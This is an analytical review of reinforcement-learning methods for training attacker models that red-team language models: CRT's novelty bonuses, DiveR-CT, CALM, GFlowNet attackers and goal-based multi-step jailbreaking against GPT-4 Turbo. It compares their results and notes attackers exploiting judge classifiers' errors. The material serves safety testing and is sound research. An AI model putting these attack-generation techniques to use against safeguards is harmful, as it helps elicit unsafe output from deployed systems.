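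These figures assume that CRT generated 40,000 prompts against Llama 2. Hong and colleagues say they changed only the target, but some of the published prompts are much longer than the 20-token limit for the other instruction-following runs, so the runs may have differed in other ways. If CRT generated more than 40,000 prompts, its success rate was lower, and 100 human prompts would be even less likely to produce a hit.

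The participants and CRT also had different objectives. The participants were trying to get text that was actually toxic, and Llama 2 may have refused them in words that the classifier correctly scored as harmless. CRT was trained to raise the classifier's score by any means, and questions about pets raised it. A fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts and have people check the responses.

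### Rewards that match the measurements

A more basic weakness of the main experiments is that Hong and colleagues measured diversity by n-gram overlap and embedding similarity, which CRT is rewarded for keeping low. The other attackers had no such reward, so CRT's higher scores show that the training worked as intended, but not that the extra variety is useful to a tester. Diversity can increase without helping a tester. For example, Beutel and colleagues found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker could easily increase its diversity by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. The limits of 10 and 20 tokens left little room for this in the main experiments.

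Two results provide some independent evidence. The n-gram bonus increased embedding diversity even though it doesn't use embeddings. CRT's toxic responses were also more varied, although neither novelty bonus depends on the responses. The second result is probably the best evidence in the paper that CRT does more than reword its prompts. But a target often repeats words from the question in its answer, so questions on more subjects will produce more varied answers even if they expose the same weakness.

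The attacker's small size also limits what the experiments can show. A model with 137 million parameters, writing at most 20 tokens, has little room to build the fictional scenarios that Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker relied on. It can mostly vary its subject and wording, which the two bonuses measure best. The main targets didn't require an elaborate strategy, since a short question was enough to produce toxic text. With the same bonuses, a larger attacker facing a more resistant target might explore new strategies, or it might put one strategy into many settings. Later tests of CRT, such as those by Zhao and colleagues, use stronger models.

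Hong and colleagues tested only for toxicity in their text experiments and only for not-safe-for-work pictures in their image experiment, with a single classifier as the judge in each case. The experiments could therefore show that CRT finds more variety within one kind of failure, but not that novelty leads an attacker from one kind to another.

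## Experiments that change how novelty is measured and weighted

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao and colleagues tested two changes to CRT. The attacker has to reach a set level of success instead of maximising it, and the embedding bonus compares a new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. They also turned the gibberish penalty into a threshold. They kept CRT's other terms and most of its settings.

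The attacker and the target both started as GPT2-alpaca, a small model. Each run produced 512,000 test prompts of up to 50 tokens, compared with 40,000 prompts of up to 20 tokens in the main instruction-following runs of Hong and colleagues. The longer history should make any weakness in CRT's averaged bonus easier to see, because repetition lowers that bonus more slowly as the history grows. The judge was the *ToxiGen*-trained classifier that had scored Llama 2's polite objections as toxic. An attack counted as a success if the judge gave the response more than a 0.5 probability of being toxic.

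### A weight that adjusts itself

Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the judge's score, $d$ the threshold and $\bar R$ the judge's average score over a batch. Ignoring momentum, Zhao and colleagues update the weight after each batch by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\, e^{\,0.2\,\lambda\,(d-\bar R)}.$$

The weight starts at 1 and cannot exceed 10. Because $\lambda$ also appears in the exponent, a large weight changes faster than a small one. If the threshold is 0.7 and nearly every prompt fails, the weight is 1.15 after one batch, 4.0 after six, and 10 after eight.

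The training algorithm then divides all the terms by the sum of 1 and the two adjustable weights, one for success and one for gibberish. If the gibberish weight stays at 1, the novelty bonuses have a third of their full strength at the start and a twelfth when the success weight reaches 10. So the attacker learns to succeed before novelty has much influence on it. In the run that Zhao and colleagues plot, the success weight climbed to its cap almost at once and stayed high for about the first 200 steps.

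After that, the weight rose and fell repeatedly. Once the attacker passed the threshold, the weight fell and the novelty bonuses drew the attacker towards less reliable prompts. Success then dropped below the threshold and, after a short delay, the weight rose again. Such swings would be a fault in a robot that had to stay within safety limits, but Zhao and colleagues believe they help here by freeing the attacker from its current topic to look for success elsewhere. They did not test this, for example by damping the swings.

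### Counting the effective number of prompts

Zhao and colleagues measured diversity partly with the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different items in a set. Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted the score from ecology in *The Vendi Score*. In ecology, a forest with a hundred species has an effective number of species close to 1 if nearly all the trees belong to one species. The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all $n$ items are identical, to $n$, when none resembles any other (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

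To calculate it, one writes down the similarity of every pair of items in an $n\times n$ table and divides the table by $n$. The eigenvalues of this table, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$, are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\log\mu_i\Big).$$

Here are its values for some invented sets of 100 prompts, next to the average distance between prompts (1 minus their similarity):

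| Set of 100 prompts | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one question | 0 | 1 |
| 90 copies of one question, 10 of an unrelated one | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 50 copies of one question, 50 of an unrelated one | 0.51 | 2 |
| 10 copies each of ten unrelated questions | 0.91 | 10 |
| 100 unrelated questions | 1 | 100 |
| 100 different questions, each with a similarity of 0.5 to all the others | 0.50 | 19 |

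Friedman and Dieng point out that average distance hardly distinguishes ten unrelated questions from a hundred. It also gives about the same value to two questions repeated fifty times as to a hundred different questions.

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to samples of 1,000 prompts, once with n-gram similarity and once with embedding similarity. Their published values are below 1, which the formula cannot produce, so they presumably divided by 1,000. A value of 0.110 would then mean 110 effective prompts. For embeddings the maximum is 0.384 rather than 1, because vectors of 384 numbers can point in at most 384 unrelated directions. The score also depends on which prompts the embedding model represents as similar, so it would still count the football and wedding prompts as different.

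### Diversity at equal success

An attacker can usually make its attacks more varied by accepting a lower success rate, so Zhao and colleagues compared methods at similar success rates. They ran DiveR-CT with thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. To bring CRT to similar rates, they lowered its weight on the judge's score from 1.0 to 0.4 and 0.3.

| Method | Attack success rate | SelfBLEU diversity | N-gram Vendi | Mean embedding distance | Embedding Vendi |
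|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| CRT, weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| CRT, weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| CRT, weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

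The largest gap is between plain RL and CRT. At a success rate near 0.87, CRT raises SelfBLEU diversity from 0.037 to 0.570 and the effective number of meanings from about 10 to 76 per 1,000. A second group therefore confirmed the main finding of Hong and colleagues, using much longer runs.

DiveR-CT adds a smaller gain, to 0.746 and about 110. Each method has only three seeds, so some differences are uncertain. The difference in mean distance (0.360 against 0.378) is smaller than the standard error of CRT's figure alone. The gains in SelfBLEU diversity and embedding Vendi are each a little over twice the combined error.

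When Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight on success in CRT, its success rate fell by half. Its SelfBLEU diversity rose from 0.570 to 0.829, but its embedding Vendi score rose only from 0.076 to 0.083, which suggests that the prompts became more varied in wording but hardly more varied in meaning. DiveR-CT had a higher embedding score at 87 percent success than CRT had at 44 percent.

DiveR-CT's advantage in the diversity of wording at the middle level depends on the measure. Its n-gram Vendi score is far higher than CRT's, but its SelfBLEU diversity is only slightly higher. Zhao and colleagues report that DiveR-CT also consistently beat the other methods on the share of n-grams that were unique, but their table shows an exception at about 69 percent success, where 67.3 percent of CRT's three-word sequences were unique, compared with 64.8 percent of DiveR-CT's.

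The ten printed examples from each method suggest how the prompts became more varied. All of plain RL's concern the same anatomical word. Eight of CRT's are yes-or-no questions that accuse a group of something. Five of DiveR-CT's ask for a joke, a slogan or a piece of satire, and the rest take several other forms. That is a wider range of approaches, although most of the prompts still seek insults against groups of people.

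### Separating the two changes

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the changes. At about 69 percent success, the thresholds come first in this comparison and the nearest neighbours second:

| Method | SelfBLEU diversity | N-gram Vendi | Mean embedding distance | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| Thresholds, whole history | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
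| Thresholds, 16 nearest neighbours (DiveR-CT) | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |

The thresholds account for 0.033 of the 0.039 gain in embedding Vendi. The nearest neighbours contributed more when they were added to CRT first, in a comparison at a success rate between 44 and 49 percent. They raised the score from 0.083 to 0.102, and the thresholds then raised it to 0.128. Both changes seem to help, but the averaged bonus, though it tends to stagnate, does not explain most of CRT's shortfall. The gibberish threshold probably contributed little, because replacing it with CRT's penalty lowered the score only from 0.123 to 0.120.

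The success threshold helps a surprising amount. If an attacker maximises novelty plus a fixed weight times success, no other attacker with the same success can be more novel, because its total would be higher. So in theory, a fixed weight that leads to 69 percent success should produce as much novelty as a threshold that leads to the same success, if both use the same bonus.

The advantage must therefore come from the course of training. CRT with a weight of 0.4 rewards novelty strongly from the start, before it has learned to succeed, whereas DiveR-CT learns to succeed first. The swings in DiveR-CT's weight may also help. DiveR-CT also differs in training separate value functions to predict the combined reward, the success score and the gibberish score. Zhao and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

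### When the reward is also the measurement

The version that compared prompts with the whole history got the best mean distance, 0.411 against 0.391 for DiveR-CT, and did worse on the other three measures. Zhao and colleagues expected this, because that version's bonus rewards a prompt's mean distance from everything the attacker has written. A set of prompts can have a high mean distance but contain fairly few distinct prompts, as the invented sets of 100 prompts show.

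None of these differences is large compared with the variation between seeds, so this is only weak evidence that rewarding the average harms the other measures. It is better evidence that a method's score on the measure it was trained to raise is a poor guide to its diversity in general, because using nearest neighbours would look like a mistake if mean distance were the only measure.

The same caution applies to DiveR-CT's lead in SelfBLEU diversity, although CRT was also trained on n-gram overlap. The Vendi scores are somewhat more independent because neither attacker was rewarded for them, but the embedding version uses the same embedding model as the bonus.

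Zhao and colleagues tried one measure from outside the training loop, the overlap between the attackers' prompts and the toxic prompts in a public safety dataset. At the middle success level, DiveR-CT scored 0.070 and CRT 0.040, which they take as a sign that DiveR-CT's prompts are closer to those of experts. However, an untrained attacker scored 0.170 even though only 0.1 percent of its prompts succeeded, so the measure probably reflects natural wording more than the ability to find failures.

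### Scoring the attacks with a second classifier

Zhao and colleagues tested for over-optimization, in which an attacker learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, by rescoring every attack with a classifier that was not used in training.

Plain RL's success rate was much lower under the second classifier than under the first. For the other methods, the drop was largest at the highest success level and smaller at the middle one, and at the lowest level the success rate rose. At each level, DiveR-CT matched CRT's success rate under the first classifier and had a higher one under the second.

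The plain-RL examples show over-optimization. The target answered the repeated question with garbled anatomical definitions, and the judge scored six of the ten above 90 percent for toxicity, though they were hardly hate speech. An attacker that repeats one question depends entirely on the judge scoring the answers to it correctly, so varying the questions gives some protection against the judge's errors.

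Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that DiveR-CT does not reward raising the score once it has passed the threshold. This can only be partly right, since their threshold applies to the batch's average and not to each prompt. The experiment does not distinguish the effect of the threshold from the effect of variety.

It is also unclear which classifier they used. The main text names a hate-speech detector built for Danish, while the appendix names the English classifier that Hong and colleagues had used as their judge. The responses were in English, so the test means much less if they used the Danish detector.

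### Fixed weights against harder targets

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the target with Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two larger models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They left CRT's weights at their defaults, and CRT's success rate fell steeply against both. DiveR-CT, with its threshold at 0.6, achieved a higher success rate than CRT and produced more diverse prompts.

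The fall apparently happened at least partly because CRT's attacker could get more reward from novelty than from high-scoring prompts. The targets' resistance alone doesn't explain it, since high-scoring prompts could still be found. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.6 to match plain RL, which presumably still succeeded about 60 percent of the time with the same weight on the judge's score.

Hong and colleagues had warned of this danger and suggested adjusting the weights automatically, which DiveR-CT's threshold does. Even against the original target, fixed weights predicted the success rate poorly. Raising CRT's weight on success from 0.3 to 0.4 increased its success rate by 25 percentage points, while raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 added only 18 more. DiveR-CT's thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave success rates of 49, 69 and 87 percent.

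Zhao and colleagues retuned CRT for the original target but not for the Llama models. Their result therefore shows that CRT's default weights do not transfer to harder targets, but not how well CRT would perform on those targets with better weights.

The success rates are doubtful because the judge was still the *ToxiGen* classifier. In the examples for Llama 3, it scored a plain refusal to supply pictures at 71 percent and the opening of a joke about somebody ordering French fries at 94 percent. If many of the other successes are like these, the success rates mostly compare how often each attacker triggered the classifier's errors.

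A separate experiment used a better judge, Llama Guard 2, which Meta built to recognise several categories of unsafe content. With the original target and success rates again roughly equal, the embedding Vendi score was 0.070 for CRT and 0.110 for DiveR-CT. DiveR-CT also produced cybersecurity attacks, which Zhao and colleagues did not see from plain RL or CRT with the same judge. This is a rare sign that changing the bonus can lead to another kind of failure, though they give examples and no counts.

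### A bonus for every token

Instead of comparing prompts with stored ones, *CALM* (Zheng and colleagues) trains a small neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error for a token shrinks as the first network trains on it, so a large error means that the attacker has seldom used that token. The bonus multiplies this error by that of another predictor, which is reset after each batch and so detects tokens that are rare in the attacker's latest output.

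The attacker receives the bonus at every token, which shows much more precisely which choices were new. But the calculation ignores each token's context, so familiar words in a new combination earn little. The method also has no gibberish penalty, and two of the four prompts printed for one task contain invented or run-together words.

Zheng and colleagues compared CALM with plain RL and CRT on a task in which GPT-2 received a US senator's name and added a few words. An attack succeeded if the added words were clean and the target's continuation contained a word from a list of offensive terms. CALM had the highest success rate against all four targets, leading by more than 35 percent against GPT-2 and more than 50 percent against Llama-3-8B. Adding CRT's bonus to plain RL made it perform worse.

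That result contrasts with the instruction-following experiments of Hong and colleagues, where the novelty bonuses raised success. It fits the idea that the best weight for these bonuses varies from task to task. Zheng and colleagues report no diversity scores for this task, so the result can't be used to judge variety. They print four examples, one for each target model, and in all four the model's continuation mentions sexual harassment, sexual assault or rape.

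### The methods on shared code

Small differences in code can change the outcome of reinforcement learning, so *RedRFT*, a paper with the same first author, reimplements plain RL, RL+TDiv, CRT, DiveR-CT and CALM on one code base. Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2 attackers with each method for 50,000 prompts against small GPT-2 targets. They ranked the methods by a score that multiplies each prompt's toxicity by its diversity and leaves out gibberish.

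DiveR-CT beat CRT, and Zheng and colleagues credit constrained training. But their default version of DiveR-CT sets a threshold only for gibberish and still maximises success. The gibberish threshold made little difference in the ablation by Zhao and colleagues, so measuring novelty against nearest neighbours more likely explains the improvement. CALM found successful prompts faster than DiveR-CT, but its prompts were less diverse.

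Zheng and colleagues also tried a new bonus, the logarithm of a prompt's distance from its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Halving that distance always lowers the bonus by the same amount, whether from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02, so this bonus penalises near-copies far more than cosine similarity does. It beat CRT and DiveR-CT by a wide margin in text continuation but did only about as well as they did in instruction following.

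The logarithm of that distance is also the diversity half of the combined score. The new attacker was therefore trained to increase part of the score used to evaluate it, as the whole-history version of DiveR-CT was with mean distance, so its wide margin is less impressive.

### Rewarding new strategies

All these bonuses measure the text of a prompt. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection against AI agents, reports that attackers can satisfy such diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, and that the attackers' coverage of unseen attacks stops growing during training. *PIPETTE* rewards its own attacker for strategies missing from a dictionary. The dictionary has to be updated during training; otherwise the attacker could keep collecting the reward for a strategy that was new only at the start.

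The method also normalises each type of reward separately within a group of attempts, as GRPO does for a single reward, before weighting and adding the results. This keeps a reward from dominating the others just because it has a wider range. However, if every attempt in a group fails, the attacker learns only from differences in coverage and format.

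## Comparisons run by developers of rival methods

Three groups have used CRT as a baseline for their own methods of producing varied attacks, and each found that its method did better. Their target models were harder to elicit unwanted responses from than those in Hong and colleagues' main experiments, so the comparisons also test the novelty bonus under more realistic conditions.

### Choosing the goals before the attacks

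An attacker trained with a novelty bonus has to discover itself which kinds of failure exist. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI instead chose the goals first and then trained an attacker to reach them. For one task, a language model wrote the goals in batches of 200 from a few examples. For another, it inferred the goal behind each of several thousand requests from human red-teamers.

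Each goal had an example attack, which seldom worked, and a criterion for success, such as whether the response gives an address. A language model judged whether each response met the criterion, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score. The attacker also earned more reward for staying close to the goal's example. Because the examples differed, this discouraged the attacker from using one attack for every goal.

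Even so, Beutel and colleagues noticed that the attacker reused the same approach on different subjects, such as repeatedly asking for a satirical newspaper column. They therefore had it make five attempts in a row at each goal. After each attempt, an automatic message stated whether it had succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, then asked for something different. From the second attempt on, the attacker also earned a reward based on how much the attempt differed from the most similar earlier one in the sequence.

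### Comparing style without the subject

All five attempts share a goal, so their embeddings will be fairly similar even if their approaches differ. An attacker rewarded for distance between embeddings could also gain by abandoning the goal. In one version of the method, Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the goal from the embeddings before comparing them.

They took the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and found the subspace they span, which contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of them. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are a basis for this subspace, then $P=Q(Q^TQ)^{-1}Q^T$ projects any vector onto it. What remains of an attack's embedding $\phi$ after subtracting the projection is

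$$\phi_{\text{style}}=\phi-\phi P.$$

Suppose embeddings have four entries, the first two for an attack's goal and the last two for its style, and the example attacks span the first two. Attack A is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and attack B is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), so they have different goals but the same style. Their similarity is 0.64, and an ordinary novelty bonus would reward the difference. The subtraction sets the first two entries to zero, so both attacks become (0, 0, 0.8, 0) and their similarity rises to 1. Attack C is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), which has the same goal as A but a different style. The subtraction lowers the similarity of A and C from 0.36 to 0.

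Real embeddings separate less neatly. The example attacks have their own style, which the subtraction also removes. When a batch has more goals, the subtraction removes more directions and leaves less to compare. Still, this is one of the few bonuses that could count the football and wedding prompts as the same trick.

Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty to discourage the attacker from padding its attacks for extra diversity, and because ordinary users are more likely to type short, simple attacks. The penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that is close to 1 up to a length of 100, about 0.75 at 150, and close to 0.5 from 200 upwards. They don't state the unit of length.

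### CRT against GPT-4 Turbo

Beutel and colleagues compared the methods on "jailbreaking", which here means getting GPT-4 Turbo to produce unsafe text. They trained three attackers with each method, all about the size of GPT-3.5, and had each one make ten attempts at 654 new goals. An attack counted as a success if OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for several kinds of unsafe content, scored the response above 0.5 in any category.

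| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker, one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain RL | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| CRT | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Goals and examples, single attempts | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Goals and examples, attempts in sequence | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
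| The same, comparing style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

CRT was more diverse than plain RL, as in earlier experiments, but only a third as diverse as the untrained attacker. The full method was a little over half as diverse as the untrained attacker. It also had the highest style diversity of the trained attackers, as expected, since its reward included that measure.

CRT's average success rate has a very wide spread. If that spread is a standard deviation, three runs with success rates of 95, 92 and 20 percent, for example, would give the published mean and spread. With runs like these, CRT would usually have succeeded as often as the other methods but occasionally failed badly.

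Beutel and colleagues read samples of the attacks and wrote that CRT's attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their seemingly high diversity score. They were judging a competitor to their own method and don't mention blind ratings. But their observation fits the analysis of the averaged embedding bonus, which an attacker can satisfy with many variations on one unusual idea.

Some features of the test put CRT at a disadvantage. CRT had been trained on single attempts, but the test required ten in a row, with messages that were not in its training. Its success rate was high on the first attempt and then fell. The test also used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable next token, so CRT lost most of the benefit of its entropy bonus.

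### Attackers that ignored their goals

Beutel and colleagues also found that the new attackers seldom achieved their assigned goals. The target's response met the goal's criterion in 15 percent of cases for the attacker that made single attempts and in only 3 percent for the ones that made attempts in sequence. Plain RL and CRT scored 0 and 1 percent, but their rewards did not depend on the goals.

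The full method produced unsafe text in 79 percent of attempts, but seldom the kind that the goal specified. The reward multiplied its main terms, but the success term was a plain average of the scores from the goal judge and the Moderation API. An attack that got the maximum API score but missed the goal still received half the maximum for success, and the attackers mostly produced attacks of this kind.

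Attempts made in sequence may have done worse because the reward for staying close to the example applied only to the first attempt. On later attempts, the attacker earned reward for differing from its earlier ones, and only the goal judge's half of the success score rewarded it for pursuing the goal.

A separate experiment on prompt injection suggests that the attackers could follow goals when their reward for success depended on it. The hidden instructions told GPT-4 Turbo, for example, to add a link or answer an unrelated question. No general classifier can detect this kind of failure, so the goal judge's score was the only reward for success. The trained attackers met between 32 and 42 percent of their goals, compared with 2 percent for the untrained attacker. Beutel and colleagues couldn't include CRT because it needs one judge that works for every attack.

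They also trained jailbreaking attackers with parts of the reward missing, using one training run per version. Diversity was not much better than with plain RL when the reward included the goal judge but not the term for staying close to the examples. Adding that term raised diversity considerably. Much of the variety in this method therefore seems to come from the examples the attacker starts with, and making attempts in sequence adds some more.

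### Sampling in proportion to reward

The second group left novelty out of the reward and changed the attacker's training objective. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the average reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so two prompts with equal rewards should appear equally often.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied this to red-teaming. If $s(x)$ is the judge's score for test prompt $x$ (a geometric mean over the target's responses), their settings give a reward of

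$$R(x)=s(x)^{10}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the reference model. Take two prompts with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 that are equally probable under the reference model. The odds between them are $(0.95/0.90)^{10}$, or about 1.7 to 1, compared with 94 to 1 in CRT's objective when they are equally novel. A prompt that scores 0.05 still has almost no chance, because the odds against it are $19^{10}$, about six trillion, to 1.

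This remains close to reinforcement learning, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty has exactly the same distribution if the penalty's weight is 0.1 and the reward is the logarithm of the judge's score. With that reward, a score of 0.95 is only slightly better than 0.90 but far better than 0.05, so the attacker is strongly discouraged from failing but has little incentive to favor one success over another.

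The training is different too. For each prompt, the algorithm reduces

$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can calculate that sum, so the algorithm learns an estimate of it. If the attacker writes a prompt more often than its reward justifies, the update makes the prompt less probable, even if it always works. The algorithm can also train on old prompts, and about half the time it takes one from a store instead of asking the attacker for a new one. CRT uses its history to discourage repetition, whereas this store keeps rare successes available for further training.

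### Retraining on the good prompts

The reference model's probability can still reduce the variety of the output. Lee and colleagues give three prompts that the judge scored above 0.9, with log-probabilities of −26, −83 and −88 under the reference model. The first should therefore appear more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others. Each long prompt is improbable, but there are very many of them, so the overall effect is smaller than this comparison suggests.

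Lee and colleagues added a second stage to deal with this. They collected the prompts from the first stage that scored above 0.7 and had a log-probability above −100. They then went back to the original attacker and trained it to imitate the collection, giving every prompt equal weight. All three prompts in the example pass both tests, so they count equally.

The second stage also made the method less sensitive to its settings. When Lee and colleagues varied the exponent on the judge's score, the first stage produced either successful attacks with little variety or varied attacks that rarely succeeded. After retraining, the attackers achieved both success and variety for most exponents. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second took about two.

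### No usable prompts from the novelty bonus

Lee and colleagues compared their method with plain RL and with "PPO + Novelty", their version of CRT. The attackers were GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, first fine-tuned on about 3,000 harmful prompts.

The novelty-bonus method's successful attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly were less diverse than those from the two-stage method. None of the novelty-bonus method's 1,024 prompts worked against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model with safety training, while the two-stage method succeeded 85 percent of the time.

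For Llama-2-7b-chat, Lee and colleagues searched the prompts from each training run for ones good enough to use in the second stage. The GFlowNet run produced 9,021, and retraining on them gave an attacker with a 63 percent success rate and an average embedding distance of 0.68 between prompts. The run with the novelty bonus produced none. Its prompts had a higher average distance, 0.85, but were useless as attacks.

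The targets' resistance can't fully explain these failures. Plain RL reached a 98 percent success rate against Gemma-2b-it by repeating essentially one prompt, and even the fine-tuned attacker, before any reinforcement learning, succeeded at least 4 percent of the time. Training with the novelty bonus therefore made the attacker worse than it was at the start, as one would expect if novelty outweighed success in the reward. Lee and colleagues say they found the two hard to balance, but they don't list the weights they used.

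The choice of judge also matters. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, to judge responses from the models with safety training. When they tried a hate-speech classifier instead, it gave high scores to plain refusals from Llama 2. In four examples, it scored the refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them at most 0.02. The attackers trained with GFlowNet, plain RL and the novelty bonus all learned to exploit this error. This adds to the doubts about the 196 hits that Hong and colleagues reported against the same Llama 2 model, although they used a different classifier.

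### Trying the prompts on other models

Lee and colleagues also tested prompts from the attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it on ten models not used in training. Between 23 and 77 percent of the two-stage attacker's prompts worked, depending on the model. Plain RL's single prompt worked 91 percent of the time on one Mistral model and never on the other nine.

This is good evidence that variety is useful in itself, because it doesn't depend on any measure of diversity. A tester with one prompt can check each new model only for one particular weakness, which the model usually doesn't have. The experiment can't show how well prompts from a working novelty bonus would transfer, because the bonus it tested produced no successful prompts.

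Another attacker, trained against Llama 2, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o with 65 percent of its prompts. That figure probably counts some harmless answers as successes. The published successes against Llama 2 include advice on growing cannabis in a garden and a business plan for selling a product at an airport. Llama Guard evaluates the prompt as well as the response, so it may flag a mild answer because of suspicious words in the prompt.

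Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), a team from the telecoms company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University, later repeated the two-stage recipe with newer models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker against the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The attacker's success rate rose from 8 to 79 percent, while the average similarity between its prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The prompts were therefore slightly more varied, but still fairly alike.

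The English attacks were about as successful against the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as against the smaller model. The attacks from a Turkish-language attacker were much less successful against the larger model, and Ozcam and colleagues think this is because the Turkish prompts were more alike. Alternatively, the larger model may be better at recognising harmful requests in Turkish. Ozcam and colleagues didn't test CRT, so their work supports the GFlowNet method but doesn't show that it beats a novelty bonus.

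### Collapse in the GFlowNet

GFlowNets can collapse too. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter attackers against a Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker, kept the successful ones, and grouped those with an embedding similarity of about 0.7 or more.

| Method | Attack success rate | Groups of successful prompts |
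|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 91.7% | 3 |
| CRT | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The ordinary GFlowNet produced about 960 successful prompts, but they fell into only 18 groups. Its Self-BLEU was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly every prompt repeated phrases from others.

Kwon and colleagues blame the estimate of $Z$. If the estimate is too low, every prompt in the batch appears to be rarer than it should be, and the update makes it more probable whatever its reward. They avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs:

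$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, and $Z$ cancels. The method ignores pairs whose rewards are close, since the difference may be noise from the target or the judge.

It also stops multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability. Instead, it looks at the seven least probable tokens in a prompt and gives almost no reward if they are too improbable on average. This rules out gibberish without favouring the prompts that the reference model would have written anyway. Kwon and colleagues tested the changes separately, and these are the numbers of groups they found:

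| How the reward discourages gibberish | With an estimate of $Z$ | With pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplying by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum probability for the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Although Kwon and colleagues emphasise $Z$, the reference model seems to have hurt results at least as much. Replacing the reference-model factor raised the count from 14 to 67, even with the estimate of $Z$ still in place. Pairwise comparison then raised it to 108, about the same as subtracting the batch average (106) or median (110). Ignoring close pairs raised the count to 121.

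The baseline may also be weaker than Lee and colleagues' full method. Kwon and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' code but don't mention the second stage, which made the original results stable. In the original paper, the first stage alone produced varied but unsuccessful attacks against Gemma-2b-it, whereas in Kwon and colleagues' comparison its attacks were successful but repetitive. Both results are consistent with a first stage that is very sensitive to its settings.

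The 134 groups may represent fewer than 134 kinds of attack. All six examples that Kwon and colleagues print from Stable-GFlowNet ask for a witty name or slogan for something disreputable, such as a scam or a drugs website. An embedding model can put these in separate groups because their subjects differ. Later experiments count strategies more directly. The successes seem robust to the choice of judge, because a second safety classifier not used in training gave a similar success rate, 93.6 percent.

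### How far to trust the baselines

The three comparisons used different attackers, targets and judges, so their scores can't be combined into one ranking:

| | Beutel and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | about the size of GPT-3.5 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Target | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma-2b-it | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
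| Judge | Moderation API | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
| Success of plain RL | 96% | 98% | 92% |
| Success of CRT | 69% | 0% | 37% |
| Success of the group's own method | 79% | 85% | 93% |

Each group had an interest in beating CRT but little interest in whether CRT beat plain RL, so their comparisons of CRT with plain RL are easier to trust. CRT succeeded less often than plain RL in all three, although the gap in the first is small compared with the spread between runs. Zhao and colleagues also found that CRT's success fell steeply against Llama models. Hong and colleagues had found that the novelty bonuses reduced success little or not at all on easy targets, but that result doesn't seem to hold for resistant ones.

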